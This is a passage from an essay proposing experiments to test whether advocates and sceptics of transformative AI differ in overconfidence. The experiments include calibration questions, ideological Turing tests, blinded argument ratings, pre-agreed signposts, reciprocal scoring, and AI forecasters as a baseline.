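The best remedy is to ask about outcomes with different causes, such as driverless taxi trips, new drugs, robot sales, court rulings and unemployment. These outcomes are also more relevant to whether AI will transform society.

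The researcher should also avoid asking about tests that AI has nearly mastered. Sarma and colleagues report that the best score on MMLU rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. Anyone can give a narrow and correct range for a score that has almost stopped changing, so questions about these tests would make everybody look well calibrated.

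### Predicting one's own rank

The same study could test whether advocates overrate themselves. After submitting their forecasts, but before any outcomes were known, participants would guess how many of their ranges would contain the true value and what share of the other participants they would beat. The forecasts should come first if participants are paid for accurate guesses, because otherwise someone could guess that she would finish last and then forecast badly on purpose.

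Everyone should predict their rank within the same mixed group. Otherwise an advocate might compare herself with the general public, and a sceptic might compare himself with other professors.

Suppose the advocates expect on average to beat 70% of participants but beat 50%, while the sceptics expect to beat 55% and also beat 50%. The advocates overplace themselves by 20 points and the sceptics by 5, which would support Ball's charge. But if the advocates expected to beat 70% and beat 75%, they would have been right to think highly of themselves. Regression to the mean complicates the Dunning-Kruger effect, but it wouldn't produce a difference between the camps here, because the researcher sorts people by their beliefs, not their scores.

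A forecaster's rank depends heavily on how fast AI progressed that year. An advocate who expects to beat 70% of the others may look modest after a year of rapid progress and boastful after a slow one. Asking forecasters to predict their rank separately in each subject, such as mathematics, revenue and robotics, would help. A forecaster with real insight should have some idea of where she will do well, whereas one who is merely optimistic will probably expect to do well everywhere.

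### A vocabulary test with fake words

Overclaiming tests would be quick to adapt to this dispute. A researcher might ask people which terms they know from a list that mixes 45 real terms from AI, economics and the history of technology with 15 invented ones, such as "reverse token hedging". Someone who claims to know 80% of the real terms probably knows a lot if they claim none of the fakes, but is at least partly guessing if they also claim 40% of the fakes.

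The economics terms may be the most revealing, because many advocates know AI well but also make predictions about growth and jobs. If advocates claimed to know more fake terms than sceptics who knew equally many real ones, that would be evidence that advocates overestimate their knowledge more. If the two groups claimed equally many fake terms, they would be equally prone to this error. Multiple-choice questions could test what participants actually know, and participants could say how sure they are of each answer.

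AI vocabulary changes quickly, and a fake term such as "reverse token hedging" could become the name of a real method during the study, so the researcher should search for every fake term before and after the test. A more serious weakness is that an advocate could fail the test and still be right about AI, because overconfidence about knowledge is only loosely related to bad forecasting. In two samples that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, overconfidence on a political quiz had a correlation of about 0.15 with errors in forecasts of world events.

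### Passing for the other side

Advocates and sceptics both tend to think their opponents have missed something obvious. In 2011 the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, arguing with the liberal economist Paul Krugman, suggested a way to check such claims. He called it the ideological Turing test, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human.

Noahpinion's *against ideological turing test* (2014) quotes the procedure for an ideological Turing test. Caplan joins five randomly chosen liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers question all six for an hour and then vote on who isn't really a liberal. Krugman then tries to pass among five libertarians in the same way. Caplan recommended the test for "anyone inclined to boast about his superior insight", so it suits this dispute.

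In a version about AI, an advocate would pose as a sceptic among five real sceptics, and a sceptic would pose as an advocate among five real advocates. If the judges can't tell who is pretending, about one vote in six will go to the impostor. Suppose that over many sessions the posing advocates get 20% of the votes and the posing sceptics get 45%. It would then be hard to maintain that advocates hold their views because they have never understood the objections. The reverse result would support that claim.

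But one side may have had more practice. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, arguing that libertarians learn the liberal view as part of their education while liberals study libertarianism only in their spare time, according to Econlib (2011). Many advocates have spent years hearing why AI won't change much, while a sceptic may have to seek out the advocates' best arguments. The researcher could give both camps the same reading list a month beforehand. She would also have to supervise the sessions, because participants could use a chatbot on their phones to write the answers.

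Someone good at imitation might pass the test without being fair-minded, and people who understand their opponents perfectly can still be wrong. In the eight-week debate in 2023, both sides could state each other's arguments fairly well, but their estimates hardly changed.

### Arguments without names or conclusions

Another experiment could test whether people judge reasoning by its conclusion. The researcher would collect short arguments from both camps, rewrite them in a uniform style and remove the author's name and the conclusion. One might read, "This quantity has doubled every seven months for six years, so it will probably keep doing so for two more." Advocates, sceptics and statisticians with no stake in the debate would rate the reasoning out of ten. They would then learn what the argument was about and which side it supported, and rate it again.

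Suppose the sceptics lower their average rating of an argument from 6 to 3 when they learn that it supports early AGI, while the advocates raise theirs from 6 to 7. The conclusion affected the sceptics' ratings more. Half of the arguments should oppose early AGI, so that each camp faces some unwelcome conclusions. The critics' charge would be supported if the advocates' ratings moved more than the sceptics' over the whole set.

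Prior beliefs could cause such a change without any loyalty to a camp, as in Kahan's gun-control problem. The researcher could isolate the effect of loyalty by randomly attributing the same complete argument to either an employee of an AI company or a sceptical professor, and telling participants the truth afterwards. It will be hard to hide an argument's real source, though, because the debate is small and many participants will recognise a famous argument however she rewrites it.

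In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking forecasters to predict one another's judgements, including how insightful others will find an explanation. Advocates and sceptics of transformative AI could likewise predict each other's ratings of arguments. If an advocate expects sceptics to rate an argument highly and they rate it poorly, she has misjudged how convincing they find it.

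### Signposts fixed in advance

Tetlock's experts changed their views less after failed predictions than their own earlier statements implied they should. Researchers could check whether advocates of transformative AI do the same by getting advocates and skeptics to agree on events that would count as evidence for one side if they happened by a certain date.

Sarma and colleagues suggest several suitable forecasting questions: whether AI will complete, without help, software projects that take people weeks; whether it will do more than half of AI research; and whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train will cope with truly unfamiliar problems. They are less hopeful about settling how fast AI will spread through the economy, because small effects now could mean either slow adoption or the early stage of a large change.

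Each participant would estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by 2035, and say what their estimate would become if the signpost happened by the end of 2027 and if it didn't. At the end of 2027, the researcher would ask for their estimate again. Suppose a sceptic starts at 10% and says he would go to 30% if AI completes the software projects. It does, and he goes to 14%. He has moved 4 of the 20 points he said he would, or a fifth. If, on signposts that went against them, sceptics moved on average half as far as they had said they would and advocates only a tenth, that would be good evidence that advocates protect their views more.

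But other events in the meantime can also affect the forecast. A sceptic might have good reason to stop at 14% if a war had cut off the supply of computer chips. Smaller signposts every few months would leave less time for such events. They would also suit how good forecasters behave, since Atanasov and Himmelstein report that people who changed their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made large jumps.

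### When people answer a different question

A badly worded question could make any of these studies fail. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It first reported that the average expert put the chance of the rapid scenario at 23%. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

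The two numbers can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If she thinks the chance of rapid progress is p, the share she should expect is:

0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

An expert who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely should answer 27%. An answer of 23% would mean that she thinks it about 4% likely. But if she expects only 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, the same 23% would mean that she thinks it about 21% likely. We can't work out what the experts believed without knowing how accurate they expected the panel to be. At least one respondent also said that he had misread the question, so some of the answers may have been ordinary probabilities.

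The institute chose the odd wording so that the question could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. A better survey would ask each expert first for her own probability for each scenario, and then for the share of the panel she expects to choose it.

The format of an answer can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If a researcher took advocates' estimates from one survey and sceptics' from another, the difference between the two groups might come entirely from the format.

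### Scoring forecasts of AGI before it arrives

Researchers can score how well people predict one another's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, even though nobody can yet score the forecasts themselves. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into two teams. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

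In a trial with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks, participants who worked under this rule were about as accurate as those who were scored on real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a third group that got no reward for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, adds that the first two groups spent the same amount of time on the questions and consulted the same number of sources.

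However, the rule can reward forecasters who make no effort. Karger and colleagues imagine forecasters who win a prize if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They would win whether they all built careful models or all said zero. Recruiting people known to be conscientious makes the lazy solution less likely.

Private knowledge is a harder problem for AI. An employee who has seen an unreleased model should ignore what they saw, because the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article, but not for a company secret that nobody on the other team can discover.

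The 2022 persuasion tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those who did it worst. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understood their opponents' arguments best were less worried. But people often assume that others think as they do, which helps them predict accurately when their own opinions are typical. Since most participants gave low estimates, those with low estimates had an advantage whether or not they understood their opponents' arguments.

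A simpler method measures how far people's own forecasts are from the consensus, without using their predictions about others. In one study that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, 175 people forecast 11 events, and their distance from the consensus correlated at 0.66 with their errors. When the researchers measured distance on some questions and errors on others, the correlation fell to 0.44. The method was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best.

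This method is hard to apply to advocates because it assumes the consensus is roughly right, which they dispute. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table compares two invented forecasters by their squared distance from that consensus and by their Brier scores, which are based on the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

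| Forecast | Scored against the superforecasters | Scored against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00001 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Scoring advocates against other people's forecasts can't settle whether they have special insight into AGI, because anyone who was right when the consensus was wrong would score terribly until the event happened. To test whether advocates know how unusual their views are, a researcher could ask them to predict the sceptics' median date for AGI, ask sceptics to predict the advocates', and compare the errors.

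### AI forecasters as a neutral baseline

AI forecasting systems might seem ideal for judging between the camps because they have no careers or friendships to protect. By July 2026, several were statistically level with superforecasters on ordinary questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

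*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a live contest that avoids this problem. Ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

*Not So Fast*, a reply to the institute from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that many of the questions could easily be answered from databases, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also asks whether the best systems make their own forecasts or mostly copy prediction-market prices. A system that copied those prices would be no more neutral than the people trading in the markets.

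The systems' record on AI itself is a bigger obstacle. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. An advocate who said 30% would have looked wildly overconfident to a researcher using such a system as a baseline, even though the advocate's forecast was much better. The systems also learn from what people write and often run on models from the companies whose progress is in dispute, so they can still be biased even though they face no social pressure.

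AI systems are not ready to judge signposts either, because that requires forecasts of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters at this.

For now, AI forecasters would be most useful on questions unrelated to AI. The researcher could ask both camps about elections, harvests and interest rates, and use the AI systems' scores to gauge how hard each question was. If the advocates' ranges were too narrow on these questions too, they would probably be overconfident in general. If their ranges were too narrow only on questions about AI, the cause would more likely be something about the subject or the community around it.
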